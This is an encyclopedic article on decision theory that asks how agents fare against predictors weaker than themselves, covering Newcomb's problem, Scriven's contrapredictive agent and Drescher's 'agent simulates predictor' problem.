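# Predictors less capable than the agents they predict

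## Newcomb's problem and two ways of judging a choice

In decision theory, the study of how agents should choose among their options, a predictor is a party that forecasts what an agent will choose and then acts on the forecast. Examples include a lender deciding whether to trust a borrower and a negotiator guessing whether the other side will walk out. Philosophers have mostly written about predictors far more powerful than the people they predict, such as gods, brain-scanning aliens and machines that almost never err. When the agent is more capable than the predictor, it may be able to work out the forecast before it chooses. In the strict sense, a weaker predictor cannot fully simulate the agent, while the agent can simulate it. The main question is whether an agent still gains by being cooperative when a weaker predictor has to recognise that cooperativeness.

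Discussion of both cases goes back to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

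| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes relies on dominance. The predictor has already either put the million in the box or left it out. Whichever column of the table applies, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

The argument for taking one box is that it has the higher expected payoff. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. One-boxers then receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000). Two-boxers receive $1,001,000 when the predictor is wrong and $1,000 when it is right, for an average of $11,000.

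Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), published in *Scientific American*, included Nozick's review of readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

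Many of the letter-writers objected that the dominance argument works only where the state of the world is probabilistically independent of the act, and here a full box is far more likely if the agent one-boxes. Nozick had considered and rejected this reply in his original essay, because of cases like the following. A student does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their middle thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The student would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The student's choice changes the odds an onlooker would give that he has the gene, but it has no effect on who his father was. Anyone who rejects dominance in Newcomb's problem therefore has to explain how the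 predictor differs from the gene.

The debate is still going on. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle behind the standard argument for two-boxing is false. They then defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### Four decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The act cannot change the probability p that the $1,000,000 is in the box, so one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes for every value of p.

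Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, learning that you took only one box is excellent news because it means the million is probably there. EDT agents therefore one-box, but the simple form of the theory also implies that the student should play baseball.

Two later theories are meant to recommend one-boxing without making that mistake. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision algorithm, wherever that output matters. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can infer what the other displays. The predictor's model of the agent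 is like the second calculator, so an FDT agent that imagines itself two-boxing also imagines an empty box. A gene contains no model of anybody's reasoning, so the agent holds the gene fixed when it imagines choosing differently.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent following it chooses the policy that looked best before it took account of its particular observations. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out, the agent considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

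EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its value. The agent fixes on the mapping with the highest score before it reads any input, and afterwards simply looks up what that mapping prescribes. FDT and UDT are close relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their own preferred formalization also ranges over whole policies.

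To weigh its options, an FDT agent has to suppose that a fixed mathematical function returns something other than what it actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. This gap matters a good deal once the agent can simulate the predictor. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so "if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty" would be no truer than "if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be full".

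### Acts and procedures

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree partly about what to evaluate. Act-level evaluation means judging a choice by what it brings about, given everything the agent knows when it chooses. Procedure-level evaluation means judging an agent's decision rule by how agents with that rule fare, including how others respond to the rule.

The economist William Bamberger, one of the 1974 letter-writers, had already noticed something like this. He complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare the alternatives open to a single person. He described their method fairly, but whether it is a mistake depends on the question one wants to answer.

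Defenders of CDT can accept both standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes how a rational person could prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, because the disposition leads the predictor to fill the box. Cultivating the disposition is rational even though the one-boxing it later produces is irrational. On this view, a two-boxer can grant that one-boxers end up richer and attribute the difference to the predictor, who rewards irrationality.

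Yudkowsky and Soares think this reply proves too little. They grant that one can always invent a predictor that rewards a silly rule, such as picking the alphabetically first option, and that this is no reason to adopt the rule. Newcomb's predictor is different, they argue, because it responds only to the act it expects, however the agent reaches its decision, so any agent can earn the million by predictably taking one box.

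Schwarz separates the two standards more sharply than they do. Someone already facing the choice does best by taking both boxes. An engineer building an agent to score well over its lifetime has a different problem, because the design affects which choices the agent will face. Schwarz accepts that the engineer's question makes sense but denies that its answer determines what is rational. He also points out that the answer depends on the environment, since a sensible engineer would not build an FDT agent in a world where somebody punishes such agents.

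The two standards disagree most clearly when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both boxes full can take either $1 million or $1,001,000. CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, while FDT and UDT agents leave the $1,000 because agents who would take it seldom find the second box full.

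Neither standard refutes the other, and studying weaker predictors won't decide between them. The predictor's ability can change the answer when we judge procedures, but it hardly matters when we judge acts, because once the forecast is made, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whoever the predictor is.

### The sensitivity rule

Let q1 be the probability that an agent with a one-boxing procedure finds the opaque box full, and q2 the probability that the same agent would find it full with a two-boxing procedure. The one-boxing procedure earns q1 × $1,000,000 on average. The two-boxing procedure earns q2 × $1,000,000, plus the $1,000 that is always there. One-boxing is therefore the better procedure when

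(q1 − q2) × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

or when q1 − q2 is greater than 0.001. The difference q1 − q2 is the predictor's sensitivity: how much likelier it is to act favourably towards a cooperative procedure than towards an uncooperative one.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) derives the same condition using causal statistics. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, and scores each theory by the average utility that would result. If x is the small sum and z the large one, CDT outscores a one-boxing EDT only when switching between the theories changes the probability of a one-boxing forecast by less than x/z.

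If a predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent, the rule becomes a threshold for accuracy. With accuracy a, one-boxers find the opaque box full with probability a and two-boxers with probability 1 − a, so the sensitivity is 2a − 1. This exceeds 0.001 when a is above 0.5005, or 50.05%. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner worked out this figure themselves, treating each extra dollar as worth the same as the last. The threshold is barely above chance because the prize is a thousand times the sum that a one-boxer gives up. If the transparent box held $500,000, the sensitivity would have to exceed 0.5 and the accuracy 75%.

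When the predictor is not equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, its overall accuracy can make either choice look better than it is. A predictor that fills the box for 30% of one-boxers and 29% of two-boxers is wrong about most one-boxers. Yet one-boxing still earns $300,000 on average, against $291,000 for two-boxing, because the predictor's sensitivity of 0.01 is ten times what the rule requires. A predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 99% of the time if 99% of people one-box. But its sensitivity is zero, so anyone who switches to two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

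*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) excludes the extreme form of this second case by requiring that the pool of participants include both one-boxers and two-boxers. The condition is sensible, but a pool with very few two-boxers would meet it, and the predictor's record would still be almost uninformative.

A subtler failure arises when the predictor relies on something that is only correlated with the agent's procedure. Suppose that nine in ten older people one-box, nine in ten younger people two-box, and the predictor looks only at age. It will be right 90% of the time, but a young person who becomes a committed one-boxer will still find an empty box, because changing procedure doesn't change their age. This is why q1 and q2 have to describe the same agent under two different procedures, not two groups of people. Sjölander draws a similar distinction between traits that precede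 the agent's choice of procedure, such as age, sex and education, and those that may change with it, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. Only a predictor that uses the second kind can adjust its prediction when the agent's procedure changes.

Under this rule, the predictor's intelligence, memory and computing speed matter only so far as they widen the gap between q1 and q2. A dull predictor may have plenty of sensitivity if it attends to the right feature, whereas a brilliant one that attends to the wrong features has none.

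### Simulation and abstract reasoning

A predictor can forecast an agent's choice in two ways. It can simulate the agent, running its program step by step to see the output, or it can reason abstractly, deducing the choice from general facts about the agent's decision rule without running the program. The standard descriptions of Newcomb's problem don't specify which method the predictor uses. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, allow it a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

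A weaker predictor cannot simulate the agent, because simulation takes resources on the scale of the agent's own, but it can sometimes use abstract reasoning, which can take little computation. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster cannot follow the lines that the grandmaster calculates. But if the beginner notices that the grandmaster has a checkmate in one move, the beginner can predict that move, because the grandmaster wants to win and will not overlook what a novice can see. The prediction is correct partly because the grandmaster is so good. Ten moves earlier, the same beginner would not have known what the grandmaster would play. Abstract reasoning works only when the general facts settle the choice. When they leave it open, a predictor may be unable to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely resembles it.

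The predictor's method also affects how a CDT agent should choose. If the predictor works by simulation, the agent may be unable to rule out that it is the simulated copy. As *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) explains, the copy's choice causally affects what is in the opaque box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more to the copy. With the standard amounts, a credence of about 0.1% in being the copy is enough to make a CDT agent take one box, provided it cares how much money the original receives. A weaker predictor that reasons in outline creates no copy, so a CDT agent facing it lacks this reason to one-box, and the case for cooperation has to rest on the procedure.

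So far the agent has chosen without knowing the prediction. Sjölander's model depends on that ignorance. It contains no causal arrow from the prediction to the act, since an agent cannot respond to a prediction it has not learned. But an agent that can simulate its predictor can run the predictor's reasoning, find out whether the box is full and only then decide, much as if both boxes were transparent. Gary Drescher has described a version of Newcomb's problem like this. The predictor must now foresee, in broad terms, what the agent will do once it knows the prediction. Does a one-boxing procedure still find the box full more often than a two-boxing one when the agent can compute the prediction first?

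## A chooser who works out the prediction and does the opposite

Agents that compute the predictions made about them first appeared in a 1960s argument about whether human behaviour is predictable. The agent in that argument only wanted to prove the predictor wrong, and the case had none of the boxes or money of Newcomb's problem.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) began with forecasts that turn out false because people learn of them. An insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record, and the driver infers that the insurer expects another accident, takes more care and avoids one. Scriven then pointed out that the insurer doesn't have to reveal anything, because a driver who has the insurer's information can work out the forecast alone.

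The theorem Scriven built on this concerns a chooser who wants above all to falsify the forecast, which he called being contrapredictive. For such a contrary agent,

u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ,

where u is the value of doing something unpredicted and ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has forecast it. In words, surprising the predictor matters more to the agent than any difference between the options themselves. Scriven also assumed that the agent is rational, knows the data the predictor works from, and can calculate what those data imply before it has to choose. Suppose the data implied that the agent will pick the third option. The agent would draw the same conclusion and pick another. So the data imply either something false about the choice or nothing at all, and the predictor cannot rationally infer what the agent will do.

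A contrary agent could also choose at random, which with n options would leave the predictor right one time in n. If the agent instead works out the forecast and defies it, the predictor is never right, which is worth u/n more to the agent. Scriven thought this a much stronger result than the familiar advice not to tell people what you expect of them. That advice applies when a forecaster has a sound forecast to keep secret, and in Scriven's case there is none. He applied the result to computers, since a contrary motive is easy to program, and to God, who could know our choices only by keeping some knowledge from us or by taking away our capacity to be contrary.

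The predictor can't get around this by working out a forecast and then reversing it. The agent copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and does the opposite of the final forecast.

### Enough time for both

The best-known reply came a year later, when Lewis and Richardson (1966) argued in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the predictor and the agent could both have enough time to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow. If the agent runs out of time, it never learns which prediction to defy. But each calculation has to cover the other, so there may be no pair of time limits that lets both finish.

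Made-up running times show why there may be no such pair. Suppose that copying another program takes one step for each step copied, plus 10 steps to set up the copy and use the result. The predictor has p steps and the agent has a. The predictor can finish only if p ≥ a + 10, and the agent can finish only if a ≥ p + 10. Both conditions can't hold, because p would then have to be at least p + 20.

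| Predictor's steps | Agent's steps | Who finishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | Predictor | The agent runs out of time and makes its default choice, which the predictor has foreseen |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Agent | The predictor has to guess, and the agent works out the guess and defies it |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | Neither | One guess meets another |

Lewis and Richardson accepted that for every predictor there is some agent that can defeat it, and that for every agent there is some predictor fast enough to forecast it. Scriven needed a single agent that defeats every possible predictor, but the first claim doesn't imply that one exists. He could get one by letting the agent calculate for as long as it likes before choosing. But if the agent may do that, so may the predictor, and then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

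Their reply preserves the general claim that behaviour is predictable, but it does not help a weaker predictor, whose situation is shown in the second row. A faster predictor could have forecast the agent's behaviour, but this one is limited to 1,000 steps.

### The defiant program

The contrary agent is easy to write as a program. In Newcomb's problem it would look like this:

```
agent():
    forecast = run(predictor)
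    if forecast is "one box":
        take both boxes
    else:
        take one box
```

Logicians call this a diagonal construction, after a method of building an item that differs from every entry on a list in at least one place. It defeats any predictor that always returns an answer, if the agent has the predictor's program and data and enough time to run the program before choosing.

A predictor can sometimes be right about such an agent if one of these conditions fails. It may have data that the agent lacks, though Scriven noted that using such data tends to reveal them to the agent, so the predictor should save them for when the stakes are high. It may base its prediction on a coin toss that the agent cannot see, and so be right half the time. Scriven also observed that an agent can overestimate its predictor, do the opposite of what a better-informed predictor would have forecast,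 and so do what the less-informed one did forecast.

Later philosophers have disagreed about how much computing time matters. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue against Lewis and Richardson that extra speed can't help a predictor that must commit to a forecast at a fixed time if a contrary agent then sees it. The agent need not be clever. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green and a red light that takes in a forecast of which light will flash and flashes the other. The box would defeat any predictor, however powerful, that had to reveal its forecast. Ismael notes that calculation speed matters only in Scriven's version, where the agent has to reproduce the forecast itself. Lewis and Richardson's reply therefore applies only to forecasts that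 the agent has to compute. An agent that can easily simulate its predictor is in much the same position as one that has been told the forecast.

Rummens and Cuypers also argue that a forecaster outside the universe would escape the problem, because its forecast would not be an event anyone inside could reach. Victor Gijsbers disagrees. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing's proof also uses a program that consults a forecast about itself and does the opposite. On this account, a forecaster outside the universe still faces the problem if the agent can carry out the same procedure. Both diagnoses imply that a weaker predictor faces the problem, since it is inside the world and the agent can run its procedure.

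### A contest of computing power

The programs above meet once, and the agent has the predictor's code. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard studied a repeated contest in which each side has to learn how the other works. In every round, a predictor and an evader each produce a 0 or a 1, having seen the other's earlier moves. The predictor wins if the digits match, and otherwise the evader wins.

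Hibbard proved that either side can win with enough extra computing. For any computable limit on how long the evader may run, some predictor forecasts every evader within that limit without error after a finite number of rounds. At round n, it runs every evader program up to n symbols long for as many steps as the limit allows, discards those that don't fit the evader's moves so far, and uses the first remaining program's next move as its forecast. Because wrong programs are discarded as they make mistakes, the predictor eventually copies either the evader's actual program or one that behaves identically. Flipping the predictor's output turns it into an evader that beats every predictor within the limit.

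This proof relies on an enormous advantage, because the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. Hibbard therefore also ran experiments with two modest programs that learned from lookup tables. The winner of each round gained table space and the loser gave some up. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the space and kept it. More frequent random moves prevented this. According to comments in the code, which Hibbard (2014) reprints in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, fast enough growth in the total space also prevented it. The experiments show that an early lead can produce a larger one when winning brings more resources, but they are weaker evidence that a fixed advantage decides the contest.

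Computing power doesn't help a predictor against an evader that makes truly random choices, because the evader wins half the rounds against anyone. If the evader uses a pseudo-random formula instead, it loses to a predictor with enough computing power to find the formula.

If neither side has a time limit, the contest is no longer symmetrical. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) analyses a similar game in which the players see only whether their digits matched in earlier rounds. When both sides must use programs that always finish, the game has no equilibrium. Whatever strategy one player settles on, even a random mixture of programs, the other has a reply that wins almost every round with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This is Lewis and Richardson's point about the order of choice, that each side can be beaten by an opponent picked to beat it.

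Brand and Dowe then allow programs that never finish, and count failure to finish as a 0. This gives the predictor a strategy that loses only finitely many rounds against any evader. It works through a list of all programs, copying each one until it loses a round. If the evader's program is number 500 on the list, counting from zero, the predictor loses at most 500 rounds. The evader cannot use the same strategy to do the opposite. If it runs the predictor's program and that program never finishes, the evader never finishes either, so both digits count as 0 and the predictor wins. To output a 1 instead, the evader would have to know that the predictor's program will never stop, which no program can determine in general. Doing the opposite therefore requires a finished prediction, while copying works even if the copied program runs forever. A weaker predictor with a deadline doesn't benefit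 from this difference, because the agent can always wait for it to finish.

### When a readable forecast is still right

In these contests the evader wins exactly when the predictor is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's money depends mostly on which forecast the predictor makes, and the agent gets nothing extra for proving it false.

Suppose the agent works out that the predictor expects two-boxing, so the opaque box is empty. The agent would have to give up the sure $1,000 to make the predictor wrong. An agent that only wants money will take both boxes, and the forecast will be correct even though the agent knew it in advance.

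Scriven allowed for this. He granted that his theorem does not apply to people without the contrary motive, and gave the compulsive and the rational benevolent man as examples of people who can be predictable even when they know the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers put the point as an equation. If an agent who learns forecast P responds with the act f(P), a correct forecast has to satisfy

P = f(P).

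For a contrary agent, f turns each forecast into the other one, so the equation has no solution. With two options there are only four response rules, and the equation has a solution for each of the other three.

| Agent's response to the forecast | Correct forecast | Payoff when the forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes whatever it is | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Takes one box whatever it is | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
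| Does what the predictor expects | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Does the opposite | None | None possible |

Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptional, and mention only an agent that always does as forecast. That seems too pessimistic, because the equation is also solvable for an agent that ignores the forecast, and even with many options, the rules that have no solution never make up more than about 37% of all possible rules. This percentage doesn't measure how common each kind of agent is, but people and machines that care about outcomes have no general reason to act like the contrary agent.

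Defying the prediction isn't even profitable here. Any forecast about the contrary agent will be wrong, so the predictor might leave the opaque box empty. The agent would then take only that box and get nothing. It would win $1,001,000 if the predictor filled the box, but it cannot make the predictor do so by threatening to prove the forecast wrong.

A weaker predictor may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. It cannot simulate the agent, as in the second row of the running-time table, but for some agents a little abstract reasoning is enough. If the predictor knows that the agent will find out what is in the box and then take whatever pays most, it can use the dominance argument to deduce that the agent will take both boxes. The deduction might take 50 steps, whether the agent has two thousand steps or two billion, so both the predictor and the agent can finish. Lewis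 and Richardson denied that both could finish mainly because this would make the contrary agent unpredictable in principle, but it would not make an agent that wants money unpredictable.

A weaker predictor can be right even if the agent can compute the forecast, and the agent can still lose a great deal of money. An agent that always takes the extra $1,000 when it is there may calculate a million times faster than its predictor and still find the opaque box empty, because two-boxing is the only forecast that would turn out to be correct.

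## Drescher's problem: an agent that can simulate its predictor

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher described on a decision theory mailing list an agent that wants only money and can compute its predictor's forecast. The problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. Vladimir Slepnev, another member of the list, published it in 2011, with Drescher's permission, in *Example decision theory problem*. Drescher noted in the comments that he had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which Wei Dai and others had already met the same difficulty.

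Drescher's problem keeps the boxes and sums of Newcomb's problem and adds two assumptions. The predictor has a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, but does not simulate the agent. The agent runs UDT and can fully simulate the predictor.

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns which forecast it produces.
2. The agent treats that forecast as settled. Whatever it now does, the opaque box holds what the forecast put there.
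3. With the contents fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor, which had to act before any of this, knew that the agent could and would reason this way. It did not need to know what the simulation would show, because the agent takes both boxes in either case.
5. The predictor therefore forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.
6. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

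The predictor forecasts the agent's choice correctly, the agent simulates the predictor accurately, and the agent then takes the larger of the two sums still available. But an agent with far less computing power could have won a million.

### Why conditioning on a known forecast changes nothing

A CDT agent takes both boxes whatever it believes about the opaque one, so simulating the predictor doesn't change its choice. The predictor can deduce this in a few steps, and the agent gets $1,000.

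An EDT agent does change its mind. Let F be the event that the predictor forecast one-boxing. The two acts are worth

V(one box) = P(F | one box) × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = P(F | both boxes) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Let F be a forecast that the agent will take one box. An agent that doesn't know the forecast and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time sets P(F | one box) at 0.99 and P(F | two boxes) at 0.01, and takes one box. Now suppose it runs the simulation and finds that the forecast was two-boxing, which makes P(F) = 0. P(F | one box) is P(F and one box) divided by P(one box), and the numerator cannot be larger than P(F), so P(F | one box) is 0. P(F | two boxes) is 0 for the same reason, and the agent compares $0 for one box with $1,000 for two. If the simulation had shown a one-boxing forecast, both conditional probabilities would be 1, and the agent would compare $1,000,000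 with $1,001,000.

A small doubt about the simulation doesn't change which option is better if the doubt is independent of the choice. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that its simulation wrongly showed an empty box, the expected payoff is $1 for one-boxing and $1,001 for two-boxing.

It is surprising that a UDT agent takes both boxes in Drescher's problem, because it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees two full transparent boxes. In the transparent case, the agent learns the contents by looking, and it evaluates its policies as if it had not looked. In Drescher's problem, it learns the contents by calculating. The forecast is the output of a fixed program, so the agent can deduce it just as it can deduce the sum of two numbers, and UDT does not require the agent to set aside what it can deduce. In the formula for UDT given earlier, M(f, E) is then zero for every policy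 f and every history E in which the predictor's program returns anything but its actual output. The agent therefore scores every policy with the same contents in the box, and the policies that take both boxes score $1,000 higher.

It is unclear what an FDT agent would do. The agent asks what would happen if its own algorithm returned "one box". The predictor made its forecast by reasoning about that algorithm, so perhaps the agent should suppose that the forecast would have been different too. But the agent has worked through the predictor's program line by line, and it could just as well treat the resulting forecast as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to reason from impossible suppositions of this kind, and FDT gives no definite answer here until someone settles that question.

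### An agent that leaves the simulation alone

By contrast, an EDT agent gets the million if the predictor knows that the agent will not run the simulation, perhaps because the agent lacks the computing power. The predictor can deduce that this agent won't know the forecast, will treat its own choice as good evidence of what is in the box, and will take one box, so the predictor puts the million in.

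| Agent | What it does about the forecast | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | May or may not compute it | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| EDT | Computes it | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| UDT | Computes it and treats it as settled | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| EDT | Does not compute it, and the predictor knows this | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Committed one-boxer | May compute it but ignores it, and the predictor knows this | One box | $1,000,000 |

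The last row shows that running the simulation does no harm in itself. A committed one-boxer can run it, learn that the million is there, and still leave the $1,000. The UDT agent loses because it acts on the result and the predictor can foresee that it will.

An EDT agent that can still decide whether to run the simulation should refuse, even if running it uses no resources. Refusing is evidence that the predictor expected the agent to take one box without running the simulation, and so filled the box, while running it is evidence that the box is empty. A CDT agent doesn't have this reason to refuse, because it will take both boxes either way.

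All of this depends on whether the predictor can tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose it fills the box for 40% of the agents that ignore the simulation and for 10% of those that act on it. The first group earns $400,000 on average and the second $101,000. If the predictor cannot distinguish them at all, it fills the box equally often for both, and ignoring the simulation costs $1,000. An agent with extra computing power can therefore still win the million, but only if the weaker predictor can predict how the agent will use that power.

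### Why the agent cannot be the predictor's simulation

The argument that a CDT agent should take one box because it might be the predictor's simulation of the agent does not apply to Drescher's agent. The statistician Neal (2006) reached that argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* by asking how Newcomb's predictor could be right nearly every time. Almost any memory can affect what a person does, so Neal thought the predictor would have to measure the person's brain and simulate the deliberation. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and you could not tell whether you were the person or the simulation.

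Neal also used this to answer Nozick's argument that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise you to take both. If you are the copy, your friend may not exist, and a friend who understood the situation would advise you to take only one.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) defends one-boxing on the same ground, which he reached independently. He points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even or odd number of letters. To predict your choice in every such case, a predictor would need so much detail about you that it would contain a second copy of you. Aaronson calls this task "you-complete", by analogy with complete problems in computer science, whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

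Neal worked out the payoffs twenty years later in *When to take one box, when to take two*. If you are equally likely to be the person or the copy, then by CDT's own standard one-boxing is better by

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

however accurate the predictor is. A copy that cared nothing for the original's winnings should choose as if it were the original, and CDT then recommends both boxes again. Neal also recommends both boxes when the predictor merely sorts people into categories, and would treat a simulation that had no consciousness in the same way.

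Drescher's predictor is more like one that sorts people into categories than one that simulates them. It deduces a choice from a description of the agent's decision rule, without reproducing the agent's deliberation about the boxes. Neal notes that a predictor could easily make perfect predictions about an AI on an ordinary digital computer by running a duplicate on a faster machine, but a weaker predictor has no faster machine. In Drescher's story, the predictor has more reason than the agent to wonder whether it is a copy, because the agent is the one running a simulation.

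Aaronson shows that a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than an agent to simulate it. One program can use about n^2.0001 steps to simulate any program that takes n² steps on an input of length n. A theorem of complexity theory rules out doing this in significantly fewer than n² steps. But the theorem applies to a single method that works on every program. It doesn't rule out a short deduction about one particular program, which is all Drescher's predictor needs.

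In 2006 Neal challenged anyone who believed in accurate prediction without simulation to hint at how it might work. A reader called Wolfgang offered a hint in a comment on Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, which gave an early version of the argument. If the argument became famous, Wolfgang wrote, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it. Most people would then get a full box, and they would do better to take both boxes. In reply to an earlier comment by Wolfgang, Aaronson said that people can tie their choice to any thought they like. That reply works for human beings, who do have odd whims, but not for an agent that always follows a decision rule the predictor knows.

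### Is the story contradictory?

Some readers of *Example decision theory problem* doubted that the story made sense. One objected that the predictor both does and does not predict correctly. We assume that the predictor foresees the agent's choice when we work out what the predictor does, but we work out what the agent does by assuming that the forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses, which would make the predictor wrong if the agent took one box.

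The agent makes the second assumption only while deliberating. It considers taking one box while the forecast stays at two-boxing, rejects the idea and takes both, so the forecast is correct. The scenario is therefore consistent, even though the agent's reasoning costs it the million. The objection does identify the step responsible for that loss, since an agent that let the forecast vary with its choice would take one box.

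Another commenter called the problem ill-posed because it confuses decision theories with strategies. In this commenter's scheme, a strategy maps observations to decisions, the world maps strategies to outcomes, and a decision theory takes a world and a set of preferences and returns a strategy. The predictor is part of the world, so it is allowed to respond to the agent's strategy but not to the theory behind it. But a weaker predictor that cannot simulate the agent's deliberations has to judge the agent partly by what it knows of how the agent thinks, and the scheme rules this out by definition.

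A commenter who called the problem underspecified had a stronger objection. Drescher did not specify what happens if the predictor cannot work out the agent's choice. If an undecided predictor leaves the box empty, an agent gains by being easy to understand. If it fills the box, an agent too complicated to follow can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. The formal versions of the problem, in which both parties search for proofs, have to specify what an undecided predictor does.

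### Is it fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claimed only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems, where the payoff depends on what the agent does or would do in that dilemma. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, but not a problem that awards a prize for following the alphabetical rule.

*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* accepts that Newcomb's problem is fair but doubts that Drescher's is. Suppose two agents take one box, the first by following a simple rule and the second after a huge calculation that happens to end in the same choice. The predictor can follow the simple rule, so it fills the first agent's box, but it cannot follow the calculation and may leave the second agent's box empty. The agents can therefore get different payoffs for the same choice because they computed it differently.

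One reply was that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that Drescher's captures something about bargaining. The questioner answered that reality can be unfair, since in some games players have a reason to eliminate anyone who exceeds a certain level of rationality. On this view, the problem may be worth studying even though losing there should not count against any decision theory.

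The respondent then asked why anyone would define fairness to exclude a problem that looks solvable. The questioner suspected that agents who do well on this problem must do badly on others. The respondent suggested an agent that first identifies the kind of problem it faces and then applies the theory that suits it. This would answer the suspicion if identifying the problem didn't affect the payoff. In Drescher's problem it may well do so, because the predictor also has to follow this first stage of the agent's reasoning, which may be too long for it if the agent is thorough.

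Another respondent had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games drawn as decision trees, programs that can consult a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop), and formulas in the logic of provability. Drescher's problem fits none of them, and this respondent had found no fair class for ordinary programs. One likely reason is that Drescher's problem depends on the agent and predictor having unequal computing time, which no longer matters when both can consult the same oracle.

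The best argument that the problem is fair uses a long series of such encounters in which both parties know how all the earlier ones went. The predictor is a logical inductor, a program that learns to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what other programs will do. If the agent keeps following one policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however the agent's code is written, and only the policy affects the payoff. A weak predictor therefore doesn't need to understand an agent's reasoning if it can learn from a record of earlier encounters. This doesn't make a single encounter fair, because the predictor must then base its prediction on only the agent's decision theory and computing power.

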